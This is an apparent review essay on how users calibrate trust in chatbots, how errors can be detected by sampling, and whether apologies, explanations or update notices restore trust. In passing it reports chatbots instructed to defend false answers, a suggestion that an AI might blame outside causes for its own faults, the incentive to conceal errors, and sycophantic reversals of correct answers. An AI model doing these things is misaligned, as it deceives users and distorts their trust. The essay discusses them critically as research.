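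The conclusion changes if the student suspects that the chatbot is misleading them on purpose. Suppose the student starts out believing there is a 1% chance that it always gives the wrong answer, a 10% chance that it has a defect and errs 30% of the time, and an 89% chance that it errs 2% of the time. Four errors in a row raise the chance that it is always wrong to about 93%. Its next answer then has about a 5% chance of being right, so the student should choose the other option.

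Students who had talked to the chatbot that was always wrong did not know whether its errors were honest mistakes or whether someone had told it to mislead them. They rated the likelihood of the first explanation at 5.7 out of 7 and the second at 5.9. Jones and colleagues worry that people will mistake a system working against them for a careless one. But the students had little evidence for telling the two apart. They had confidently given two of the chatbot's four wrong answers themselves, so an honest advisor could plausibly have made the same mistakes.

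Students also rated this chatbot's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them followed it on the last question. They may have thought it was unreliable but still more likely to be right than their own guesses.

### Rejecting an answer without losing trust in its source

In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when students without feedback disagreed with the chatbot, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But those who had resisted its false claims followed it just as readily on the last question, so they had apparently doubted those claims without concluding that the chatbot was unreliable.

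This resistance depended on how sure people were of their own answers. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that among people who were 50% confident, the chatbot was only about one percentage point more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Among those who were 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points. People who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade.

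Users who are usually right about a subject can judge an advisor by how often it agrees with them, but the experiments removed this clue. If a user's confident beliefs about two-option questions are right 90% of the time, an advisor that is right 95% of the time will agree with them on 86% of those questions, and one that guesses will agree on 50%. In the first four conversations, however, the researchers used two confident answers that were right and two that were wrong, and had every chatbot agree with two and dispute two, so users could not tell from agreement which chatbot was reliable. The experiments therefore show what happens when people's own knowledge doesn't help them judge an advisor, though many users will have knowledge that does help.

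Agreement can also mislead users. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) varied how often advisors were right separately from how often they agreed with the participant. Without feedback, participants' stated trust followed agreement rather than accuracy, although accuracy had some effect on how much the advice changed their confidence. A chatbot that shares its user's misconceptions may therefore seem more reliable than one that corrects them.

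### Chatbots and human advisors

In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues compared a GPT-5 chatbot with human advisors, who were other participants with the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. The 386 participants were American adults recruited online. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the advisor was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. Across all conversations, people ended up with the advisor's assigned answer 83% of the time when the advisor was the chatbot and 65% of the time when it was a human.

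An advisor's record affected people's choices more when the advisor was a chatbot than when it was a human. On the last question, 90% of people switched to the chatbot's answer if it had always been right, and 55% did if it had been right half the time. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. So a chatbot that people had seen get two of four answers wrong was about as persuasive as a human they had seen get all four right.

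This seems to conflict with algorithm aversion, but these participants were not choosing between a human and a machine. The researchers called both "an advisor", though 94% of those who talked to the chatbot guessed what it was. The human advisors also explained themselves badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile high. People can doubt a correct answer because of a poor explanation, and they can miss a mistake when the advisor sounds fluent.

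Participants sided with the chatbot in 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, before it had a track record, and with the human advisors in 50%. Four correct answers raised the chatbot's influence little, if at all. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high, so experience mostly lowers it. Without feedback, trust may stay high regardless of the chatbot's accuracy.

### How far the results apply

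The evidence about missing feedback comes entirely from students at one American university, because everyone in Experiment 4 received feedback. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and in Experiment 1 the conversations lasted just over a minute on average. A user has more chances to notice a chatbot's errors over months of conversation, and more reason to look for them before spending money on its advice.

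The instructions to defend false answers, which chatbots do not normally have, probably made errors harder to notice, because a chatbot that has made a mistake inadvertently may correct it when a user objects. But Jones and colleagues suggest that advisors may be more persuasive when their errors are inadvertent. When the chatbots had to defend a false answer to someone who disagreed, they conceded in 11% of conversations, compared with only one of the 1,467 conversations in which they defended a true answer. A concession was therefore strong evidence of an error. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so arguing back may expose fewer mistakes in newer models. Both models are now out of date, and the researchers did not test how people respond to their successors.

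### What people notice for themselves

People with relevant training can sometimes recognise wrong advice before anyone tells them. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians read 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated their trust in it, then learned whether it was correct. They trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale.

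The fifth case is more informative than the later ones because the first four recommendations had all been correct. By the later cases, participants had seen the AI make several mistakes, which could have made them suspicious in general. In one of the two sets of cases, average trust fell from 5.4 on the fourth case to 3.6 on the fifth, before participants learned that the fifth recommendation was wrong. Still, 28 of the 68 participants accepted it. One case in each set is limited evidence, and these errors may have been unusually easy to spot.

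Overall, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and 84% of the correct ones. That served them well in the experiment, where most recommendations were wrong, but it would work badly with a reliable AI. If an AI were right 95% of the time and clinicians rejected the same shares of right and wrong advice, 86% of the recommendations they rejected would be correct. Clinicians would probably reject less advice from a better system, but when errors are rare, most answers that look wrong may still be right. This is another reason to check them before rejecting them.

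Most users are not experts on the subject they are asking about. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 real conversations and found 12 chatbot answers that made factual claims. Nine of the 12 contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly inexact numbers or invented books attributed to real authors, and users did not always notice them. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the chatbot until it made something up. Twelve answers are too few to estimate how often chatbots make errors, but they show why a non-expert could miss one.

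### Doubting, checking and relying

A user can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still miss the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether users doubt answers, check them and notice errors. It focuses on chatbots that speak for an organisation, because people may assume that the organisation stands behind the answers. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible.

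Blanchard and colleagues found little direct evidence about such chatbots, so they drew mostly on experiments with AI search tools and similar systems. All 18 studies in their comparison examined whether people relied on the AI's answers, but only six examined checking and two examined scepticism. When people accept a wrong answer, researchers therefore often can't tell whether they never doubted it, doubted it but did not check, or checked and missed the error, and each of these failures needs a different remedy. Citing sources seems to help by making answers easier to check, whereas general warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects. None of the studies tested whether people are more careful with subjects where errors are more likely or more harmful.

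Sources help only if users can look them up. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 chatbot answers and the users' replies to them. Of the answers that qualified for the comparison, 31.9% attributed claims to some source, but only 1.33% gave a web address.

In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and found that 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so. Pyae argues that checking can be a routine habit and need not be a sign of distrust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified answers and 51% said they did so selectively. Some of the selective group checked only what seemed wrong or unclear to them, a habit that misses plausible errors.

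In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six factual questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer and a web search button. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A browser extension recorded that 82 participants consulted websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots less were more likely to look elsewhere, but whether an answer was wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked it.

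Consulting ordinary websites did not make people noticeably more accurate either. The researchers had picked questions on which search results were confusing or contradictory, so this finding may not apply to simple questions, such as when a museum opens. It does show that people can look something up and still not find out whether it is true.

### Checking a sample of answers

A user who rarely sees a mistake may have a good chatbot or may be missing its errors. Suppose a chatbot is wrong either 2% or 20% of the time, and the user notices only a tenth of its errors. Fifty answers without a noticed error are only about 2.5 times as likely from the better chatbot as from the worse one. If the user had checked all fifty and found no errors, that result would be more than 25,000 times as likely from the better chatbot. Even five checked answers, all correct, are slightly stronger evidence for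 the better chatbot than the 50 unchecked ones.

The user should pick some of the answers to check at random, because a random sample will, on average, include plausible errors in proportion to how often they occur. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, but only three of those look odd. A user who checks the five oddest-looking answers might find all three, but can't use that 60% error rate to estimate how many of the other 95 are wrong. In this case, seven are. The user can still check suspicious answers to catch more errors, but should leave those extra checks out when estimating the error rate.

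The table shows how likely a random sample is to contain no errors, assuming that errors are independent and that checking always reveals them.

| The chatbot's real error rate | 5 answers checked | 20 answers checked | 60 answers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 30% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 5% |
| 20% | 33% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 50% | 3% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A few checks are enough to expose a very bad advisor. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a single check would have revealed an error by the chatbot that was always wrong. Telling a good chatbot from an excellent one takes far more checks, because a chatbot with a 5% error rate will often give 20 correct answers in a row. If a check catches only half of the errors, a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time has a 12% chance of passing 20 checks, compared with 1% if errors were always caught.

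The sample should also come from the kind of question the user cares about, so the traveller could look up every fifth answer about train connections. These checks would give users the feedback that the students in Experiment 2 lacked, and can raise trust as well as lower it.

Sampling works less well for deciding whether one long answer is free of errors. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculated what a reader learns by checking some of the claims in an AI-generated text and finding no errors. If a text contains 40 claims and two are false, a reader who checks five at random will miss both 76% of the time. A reader who initially thinks the text is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two would have to check five claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, and find no errors to become 80% sure that it contains none. Adding true claims makes the false ones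 harder to find, so a long, mostly accurate answer can be especially difficult to confirm as error-free.

A traveller who has checked 20 of a chatbot's answers about trains and found them all correct has good reason to trust it on trains in general. If a week's itinerary depends on one connection, they still need to check it.

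## Do apologies, promises and explanations restore trust?

After sending the traveller to a locked museum, the chatbot might apologise, explain what went wrong or promise to check opening days in future. Trust repair is anything an advisor or its maker does after an error to restore trust. In experiments, explanations and notices of a technical fix have generally worked better than bare apologies. Promises have done little to restore trust, and denials have tended to reduce it further. But people also regain trust when an advisor starts giving correct answers again, so in many experiments it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from the message.

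### The theory behind trust repair

An apology expresses regret for an error, a denial rejects responsibility for it, a promise commits the advisor to doing better, and an explanation gives the cause. Some researchers also study compensation, as in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*. Messages often combine several of these. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: an expression of regret, an explanation, an acceptance of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise and a request for forgiveness. The "apology" in one experiment may therefore include what would be labelled an explanation or a promise in another, which is one reason results are hard to compare.

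Researchers took these categories from studies of how people regain each other's trust. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks, 2004) compared apologies with denials after two kinds of alleged failure. An accountant who files a wrong tax return has failed in competence if they didn't know the rules, and in integrity if they knowingly broke them to please a client. Apologies restored more trust than denials when the alleged failure was one of competence, and less when it was one of integrity.

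The usual reasoning is that people expect even able workers to make occasional mistakes, so admitting one loses little trust and shows a willingness to improve. But they tend to treat a single dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character, so admitting one loses more trust than expressing regret can restore. People who had apologised regained more trust than those who had denied the accusation if proof of guilt emerged later, but those who had denied it regained more if proof of innocence emerged.

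Under this theory, the AI should apologise for sending the traveller to a locked museum. Giving the wrong opening hours looks like a failure of competence, and denying the error would contradict what the traveller saw at the door. But users do not always see an AI's mistakes as honest ones, as Jones and colleagues found with a chatbot that was always wrong.

People seem to make the same distinction with robots. In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's failures of integrity damaged moral trust more, while its failures of competence affected trust in its performance. After both kinds of failure, denials made people more uncomfortable than apologies or compensation did. There was therefore no sign that denial works better after a failure of integrity than after one of competence, though discomfort is not the same as distrust.

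Attribution theory, which describes how people explain events, classifies causes by where they lie, whether they last and whether anyone could have controlled them. A message can place the cause of an error inside the chatbot (it misread the timetable) or outside it (the museum published the wrong hours). *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* cites research finding that, after a failure of competence, an apology that accepts full blame restores more trust than one that blames circumstances. A person who accepts the blame at least seems to know what needs fixing. With software the effect could be the reverse, because a user who thinks a program cannot learn from its mistakes may take an admission of fault to mean that the fault is still there.

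### Apologies and blame

In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, Kim and Song tested whether an artificial agent regains more trust by blaming itself or an outside cause when it apologises. The 193 participants made investment choices in a stock-market scenario with the help of a human-like or machine-like agent, which failed and then apologised in one of these two ways. According to *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), the human-like agent regained more trust by accepting the blame, while the machine-like agent regained more by blaming circumstances. Today's chatbots are hard to place in either group, because they write fluent, personal prose but most of their users know that they are software.

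*Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026) measured how people used the advice as well as how they felt about it. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by a company that sells AI services, describes the paper's two studies. Participants estimated either a weight or an attractiveness score with advice from an AI or a human expert. The advisor gave accurate estimates and then made a large error. The advisor then gave no apology, a simple apology, an apology that blamed the advisor's own limitations, or an apology that blamed an outside cause. The researchers compared how much participants relied on the advice in their estimates before and after this message.

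A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. When the advisor apologised, the weight of advice, which measures reliance, still fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human expert. People's stated confidence in the advice did not clearly differ between the two advisors, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in reliance.

Explaining what caused an error helped restore reliance on the AI for judging weights but not attractiveness. Explanations that blamed an outside cause worked better than those that blamed the AI's own limitations, and they helped the AI more than the human expert. According to OwnYourAI, the researchers think people assume that an AI's competence is fixed.

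The two kinds of blame were not very different, though. One apology blamed the AI because the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. The other blamed a supposedly outside cause, that the information fed into the AI lacked similar images. A user could reasonably see both as defects of the AI, since missing information would also affect its next answer about a similar image. People may simply have preferred the more concrete explanation.

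That could help explain why a smaller study suggested the opposite. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) asked 37 people about AI agents that had made mistakes. Agents that openly accepted blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent, likeable and better at recovering from errors than those that blamed others. Blaming somebody else is ruder than pointing to missing data. The study also measured impressions, and people can like an advisor more without following its advice.

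Research on robots is just as divided. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes apologies that accept blame as dependable across different kinds of failure. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which blaming outside factors repaired trust best and attributing the failure to the robot's integrity repaired it least. Some of the variation comes from differences between users. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) found that apologies and denials both worked better on people who believed the robot had more conscious experience. An apology could therefore reassure some users and do nothing for others, even if its average effect is close to zero.

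When people choose between apologies, they tend to prefer ones that explain the error. Ashktorab and colleagues showed 162 people conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice said she wanted to solve problems and work in a team, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In another, it cited an article that did not exist, and in a third it gave what seemed to be the wrong time for a reservation. For each error, participants chose between pairs of apologies. A rote apology was little more than "I'm sorry", an explanatory one described how the error happened, and an empathic one focused on regret and the harm to Alice. The correction that followed was the same each time, so it could not influence the choice.

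Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology, but they favoured the empathic one after the biased career advice. They had no clear preference after the invented article, although they considered that error serious. These results reflect which wording people liked more than whether they trusted the chatbot. Participants did not have to decide whether to follow its next answer, and every version included an apology, so the experiment cannot show whether even the most popular wording works better than a plain correction.

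### Explanations

In *Can “AI” Repair Trust?* (2025), Björn Konopka and Manuel Wiesche compared apologies with explanations directly. They had 357 people use a customer service chatbot for a simulated online shop. The chatbot either misunderstood a request or failed to understand it at all. It then apologised, asked the customer where it had gone wrong, showed a local explanation, or offered counterfactual options. A local explanation shows how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, for example a weight of +0.78 for jeans and −0.13 for a cap. Counterfactual options are alternative answers that the customer can select.

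After a chatbot failed, apologies, local explanations and counterfactual options left customers with more trust than no repair did, but asking them for help did not. Human-like repairs (apologies and questions) did not differ significantly overall from technical ones, but repairs that the chatbot carried out alone did better than those that needed the customer's help. Customers who have just watched a chatbot fail may resent having to do part of its job.

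In a second experiment, with 261 people, the two kinds of repair again restored trust to a similar degree. But significantly more people continued to use the chatbot after the technical repairs, according to TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*. A company that measured only trust would have missed this difference. The extra use does not necessarily reflect greater confidence in the chatbot, because clicking on one of three alternatives is easier than working out what to do next after an apology.

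Evidence from financial advice is weaker than it looks. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, Han and Ko (2025) gave 294 South Korean adults who had invested in funds three rounds of hypothetical advice. Half had an AI advisor and half had a human one. In the second round, about two-thirds of the participants learned that their advisor's recommendation had turned out badly. Half of that group then read an explanation that attributed the losses to a decline in the biotech sector, global interest rates and too little diversification, and gave guidance for future decisions. All participants rated their trust on a seven-point scale in each round.

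The bad result clearly lowered trust in the second round, with no detectable difference between the human and the AI advisor. People who knew more about finance lost more trust and also regained more. The table shows average trust at the beginning and end.

| What participants experienced | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice throughout | 4.60 | 4.88 | +0.28 |
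| An error, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 | +0.25 |
| An error and no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 | +0.18 |

Han and Ko conclude that explanations repair trust, because trust rose more between the second and third rounds among people who had received one than among those who had not. But the two groups started at almost the same level and finished only 0.02 points apart, so the larger rise means that trust had fallen further in the second round among people who received an explanation. An anonymous reviewer of the paper also thought the pattern suggested that explanations might not matter by the third round. Trust rose by a similar amount among people who had never seen an error, which suggests that something common to all three groups, such as growing familiarity with the task, accounts for much of the gain.

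In a conference abstract about a three-round experiment with 294 participants, Han and Ko (2026) report that brief explanations reversed 79–92% of the initial damage to trust, satisfaction and reliance. In the 2025 paper, trust in the explained group had more than fully recovered by the third round, so these percentages presumably use a different baseline. Either way, the recovery in trust can't be attributed to explanations, because trust recovered just as much among people who received none. "Reliance" here also means a stated intention to continue using the advisor, and participants had no money at stake.

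### Separating the words from the answers that follow

To measure the effect of an apology, promise or explanation, researchers have to compare people who receive the same answers after it. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) did this with a simulated AI that named shapes for 150 people and animals for another 150. Half of the pictures showed familiar things, such as rectangles or cats, so participants could see when the AI was wrong. The rest showed invented shapes or obscure animals, such as markhors, and participants were no better than chance at judging the AI's answers about them.

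The AI was correct on 80% of the first ten pictures, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten. During the second ten, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Before the last ten, each participant saw an apology, a denial, a promise, a notice that the AI's model had been updated, or no message. The table shows how much each message group's final trust differed from that of the group that saw no message, as implied by the comparisons Pareek and colleagues report.

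| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |

Only the update notice clearly did better than silence. With 30 people in each group, the effects of the apology and the denial could be due to chance in either task alone, but each effect had the same direction in both tasks. The apology did significantly better than the denial. The promise made no difference, even though, like the other messages, it opened by acknowledging the participant's loss of trust and ended with a hope of regaining it.

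The update notice raised trust by about as much as the whole period of poor performance had lowered it. It left trust higher than at the start, although the AI was no more accurate than before.

Full recovery of trust would have been too much for someone who thought the AI's accuracy was fixed, although Pareek and colleagues consider it a problem that better answers alone did not achieve it. Starting with no strong opinion, such a person would estimate the accuracy at 80% after ten pictures, 50% after twenty and 60% after thirty. Their trust should therefore regain only a third of its loss over the last ten pictures. Participants in the silent group came fairly close to this. Trust after a denial stayed similar to its level in the bad run, so the gap between denial and silence suggests that better answers alone recovered about a third of the loss for shapes and half for animals. The comparison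 is rough because points on a trust scale are not probabilities.

A user who believed the update notice could reasonably ignore the first twenty answers and judge the new model on the last ten. That would justify returning fully to the original level of trust, but not exceeding it. The notice can therefore have a large effect on a sensible user without appealing to emotion, if the user has reason to believe it.

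Participants' comments suggest why the other messages did less to restore trust. Some felt that an apologetic AI deserved a second chance, while others objected that an AI has no feelings. The promise sounded insincere to some, and one participant lost trust because they assumed the AI had already been doing its best. The denial struck some people as deceptive because they had just watched the AI misidentify familiar shapes and animals. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that denials backfire when there is proof of guilt. A denial can make an apparent failure of competence look like a failure of integrity. The update notice seems to have had the opposite effect on one participant, who stopped suspecting the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose.

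### Repeated errors and broken promises

Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that failed three times and used apologies, denials, explanations or promises to regain their trust. *When Robots Say No* reports that none of the four fully restored trust. *WSM-Aware HRI*, which reviews this kind of research, concludes that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring people's belief in a robot's ability and integrity as failures accumulate.

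Each new failure is further evidence about the advisor's reliability, so trust would end up lower after the third error than after the first even if every apology had the same effect. The inexperienced user in the earlier calculation, whose trust fell from 95% to 86% after one error, should lower it to 79% after a second and 73% after a third. Esterwood and Robert's robot also kept failing, so people may not have had time to regain trust before the next failure. To show that repairs lose their effect with repetition, an experiment would have to compare people who receive a message after every failure with people who see the same failures without a message, and find that the difference in trust between the groups shrinks.

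Promises also carry the risk of being broken. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which trust fell more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler repairs. If the traveller's chatbot promises to check opening days and then sends them to another closed museum, they have a second wrong answer and a reason to disregard its promises. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, a promise did no better than silence even though the AI improved afterwards, so having a chatbot make promises seems to risk losing trust for little benefit.

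Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again*, had 54 people work on a physical task with a robot that failed repeatedly. Trust fell less when the robot repeated the same kind of failure than when it failed in different ways. This is reasonable because failures that share a cause are weaker evidence against the robot than separate ones, even though repeating a mistake can look like a failure to learn. People also gave better ratings to robots that showed even partial awareness of their failures, particularly after failures of grasping and planning.

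### When to admit the error

In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (Klein, Wurm and colleagues, 2026), people built LEGO cars with instructions from an AI assistant based on a large language model. They trusted the assistant more when it admitted its mistakes than when it made no attempt to repair trust. Admitting mistakes early tended to work better, but the benefit did not depend on admitting them early.

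Part of the advantage of early trust repair could be that the correction is more useful then. When someone is building a model car, one wrong step can spoil the next, so an early admission saves work. If the apology for a misplaced brick comes late, the builder may already have found the mistake and taken half the car apart.

An earlier experiment suggests a different time for repairing trust. *When Robots Say No* reports that, in a simulated emergency, more people followed a robot out of a building if it tried to repair trust during the emergency than if it had done so earlier, after its mistake. A message may have more influence if people read it when they are deciding whether to rely on the advisor again. In the LEGO task, people make that decision at the next step, so a message soon after the error also reaches them just before they need the assistant again. The traveller who found the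 museum locked may not consult the chatbot again for days, and by then may have forgotten its apology while still remembering the error.

An advisor can also reveal an error before anyone else does. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) compared how people responded when a social chatbot, Drew, corrected its own false claim and when another source corrected it. Both kinds of correction changed mistaken beliefs equally well, but only self-correction preserved Drew's reputation for trustworthiness and expertise. When another source made the correction, a minority of people interpreted the error charitably, but even they rated Drew lower than people who saw it correct itself did. Some people's trust did not return to its original level even after the self-correction.

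A company might fear that a chatbot will lose more trust by correcting itself than by staying silent, since the user might never have noticed the error. The Drew experiment compares self-correction with exposure by someone else, which is the right comparison only if the error would have come out anyway. A user who never discovers the error has no reason to trust the chatbot less, so concealment would look better to a company that measures only trust, even though the user may act on the wrong answer.

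### Counting higher trust as success

Most of these experiments treat a repair as successful if it raises trust, whether or not the advisor deserves it. In *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023), Pak and Rovira discuss trust repair in the context of both distrust and overtrust. A message that only raises trust can help with distrust but makes overtrust worse. Klein and colleagues describe admitting failures as important for calibrating trust, but an increase in trust is not evidence that people trust an assistant the right amount.

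In their conference abstract, Han and Ko propose that financial firms should aim to restore at least 80% of lost trust after an error. This target doesn't depend on how good the advice is. Suppose a customer thinks an advisor is right 95% of the time, when it is actually right 80% of the time, and an error lowers the customer's estimate to 86%. Restoring 80% of the nine-point loss would meet the target, but it would raise the estimate to about 93%, which is 13 points too high instead of six.

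Continued use has the same weakness as a measure. Konopka and Wiesche's finding is good for customers if the shop's chatbot can solve their problem after a failure, but if it can't, the explanations only keep them talking to it for longer. Weight of advice has this weakness too. In the apology experiments that OwnYourAI describes, a repair that restored people's reliance on an AI would count as a success however bad the AI's next estimate was. The researchers suggest that it might sometimes be permissible for an AI to blame outside causes for an internal fault, for example to keep people calm while they use a navigation aid. That would give drivers more reason to follow a system whose fault nobody had fixed.

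Pareek and colleagues' experiment is better than most in this respect because they set the AI's accuracy themselves. But the AI improved from 20% to 80% in every group, so a message that encouraged people to trust it again was bound to look helpful. They recorded whether participants accepted each of the AI's answers but compared the messages only on trust ratings, so it is unclear whether the update notice improved anyone's decisions.

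A fairer test would give the same message to people whose advisor improves and to people whose advisor does not, and count correct decisions. Suppose people are right 60% of the time on their own and can't tell when the advisor is right. After an error, they follow the advisor on 60% of questions if they see no message and on 80% if they see an apology. If the advisor is now right 90% of the time, the apology raises the share of correct decisions from 78% to 84%. If the advisor is right only 40% of the time, the apology lowers that share from 48% to 44%, even though a trust questionnaire would show higher trust in both groups.

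## Is an AI's apology or explanation evidence that its next answer will be better?

When the traveller complains about the locked museum, the chatbot apologises and gives a reason for the mistake. People often trust an advisor more after a good explanation, but this message should raise the traveller's trust only if a chatbot that will do better is more likely to send it than one that won't.

### When a message is evidence

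In the earlier example of a hidden defect, one error raised the chance that the chatbot was defective from 10% to 62.5% and its expected error rate to 19.5%. If sound and defective chatbots both apologise after every error, an apology does not change those figures.

A corrected source can do better. Suppose that after an error, a sound chatbot finds a page that confirms its corrected answer 80% of the time, and a defective one does so 20% of the time. The traveller opens the page and sees that it does confirm the correction:

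chance of a defect = (0.625 × 0.20) / (0.625 × 0.20 + 0.375 × 0.80) = 29.4%

expected error rate = 0.294 × 0.30 + 0.706 × 0.02 = 10.2%

The traveller has to open the page, because a defective chatbot can produce a link as easily as a sound one.

A fix changes the chatbot rather than revealing what it was already like. If independent tests show that an update removes such defects nine times out of ten, the chance of a defect falls from 62.5% to about 6%, and the expected error rate falls to less than 4%. An announcement without tests is weaker evidence, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work.

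Compensation is evidence of reliability only if it costs an unreliable advisor more than a reliable one. Paying the traveller €50 for a wasted morning costs a careless company as much as a careful one. A promise to pay €50 for every future error is better evidence. Over 100 answers, a company would expect to pay €100 if its chatbot is wrong 2% of the time and €1,500 if it is wrong 30% of the time. But the promise is still weak evidence if customers seldom notice errors or bother to claim.

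### The philosophers' case against chatbot apologies

Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that a chatbot cannot really apologise. They start with the philosopher Nick Smith's account of the weightiest kind of apology, which has twelve typical features. For example, the person apologising gets the facts right, is responsible for the wrong, regrets it and commits to not repeating it. A recorded apology to callers for a long wait has almost none of these features, and Magnus and colleagues think a chatbot's apology is closer to that recording than its wording suggests.

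Smith treats his list as an ideal, so falling short of it does not rule out a lesser apology. Magnus and colleagues therefore add two arguments. First, apologising is an act, not just a description, and it requires attitudes about oneself that a chatbot lacks. A chatbot writes "I'm sorry" because people often wrote it in the text it learned from. Second, an apology repairs a relationship between parties who can hold each other to account and deliberately change how they behave. If a chatbot does better after apologising, they argue, the improvement doesn't come from a change of heart expressed in the apology.

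In one of their examples, a user began a new chat with Microsoft Copilot by complaining that an earlier wrong answer had cost them $130. Copilot apologised, then asked what the topic had been. Whatever one thinks about machine minds, the apology wasn't evidence of anything, because a user with an unfounded complaint would presumably have received the same reply.

Other philosophers have argued that people can learn about the world by pretending that a chatbot's output is a set of assertions, just as they can use Orion's belt to find their way around the night sky without believing in a giant hunter. Magnus and colleagues accept this for statements of fact but not for apologies. They argue that pretending a chatbot asserts something about trains directs attention to trains, but pretending it is sorry directs attention only to its imaginary feelings.

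An apology that names a specific error can be informative. "I'm sorry, the museum is closed on Mondays" makes a claim about the museum and indicates which of two conflicting answers the traveller should discard, which is useful in a long conversation. "Correction: the museum is closed on Mondays" would convey the same information without the regret. Magnus and colleagues concede that a more capable system could convey information by apologising more for graver mistakes and declining to apologise when it had made none.

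### Do apologies predict what an AI does next?

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether apologies predict behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the previous round had supposedly ended, and each copy decided whether to apologise. The copies then saw each other's messages and chose their next moves. The study used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral's Large 3.

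After defecting against a cooperating partner, Claude was more likely to cooperate in the next round if it apologised (about 73% of the time) than if it did not (41%). After both players had defected, Mistral was less likely to cooperate if it apologised (about 49%) than if it did not (94%). GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always cooperated after defecting, but they also apologised almost every time, so an apology gave their partners no extra reason to expect cooperation.

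In a second experiment, an apologising model could also take on some of its partner's penalty points. After defecting against a cooperating partner, Claude took on points in 14 of 30 games, but it cooperated on the next move in only five of those 14. When it apologised without taking on points, it cooperated in at least nine of 16 games. Mistral took on points in all 30 of its games and cooperated in 18. This was a weak test of compensation that involves a real sacrifice, because the transferred points had no effect on later payoffs and the game ended after the next move. Cooperation also differs from accuracy, since a model could be trying to help and still give the wrong opening time for the museum.

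### Retracting answers that were right

A retraction is better evidence of an error if the model rarely retracts right answers, but early results were discouraging. In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment by Laban and colleagues, models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "Are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by an average of 17%. Around the same time, Sharma and colleagues found that AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is called sycophancy. They traced it partly to training on the preferences of human raters, who sometimes favoured agreeable answers over accurate ones. More recent work counts changes in both directions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a switch from right to wrong under pressure regressive sycophancy and a switch from wrong to right progressive sycophancy.

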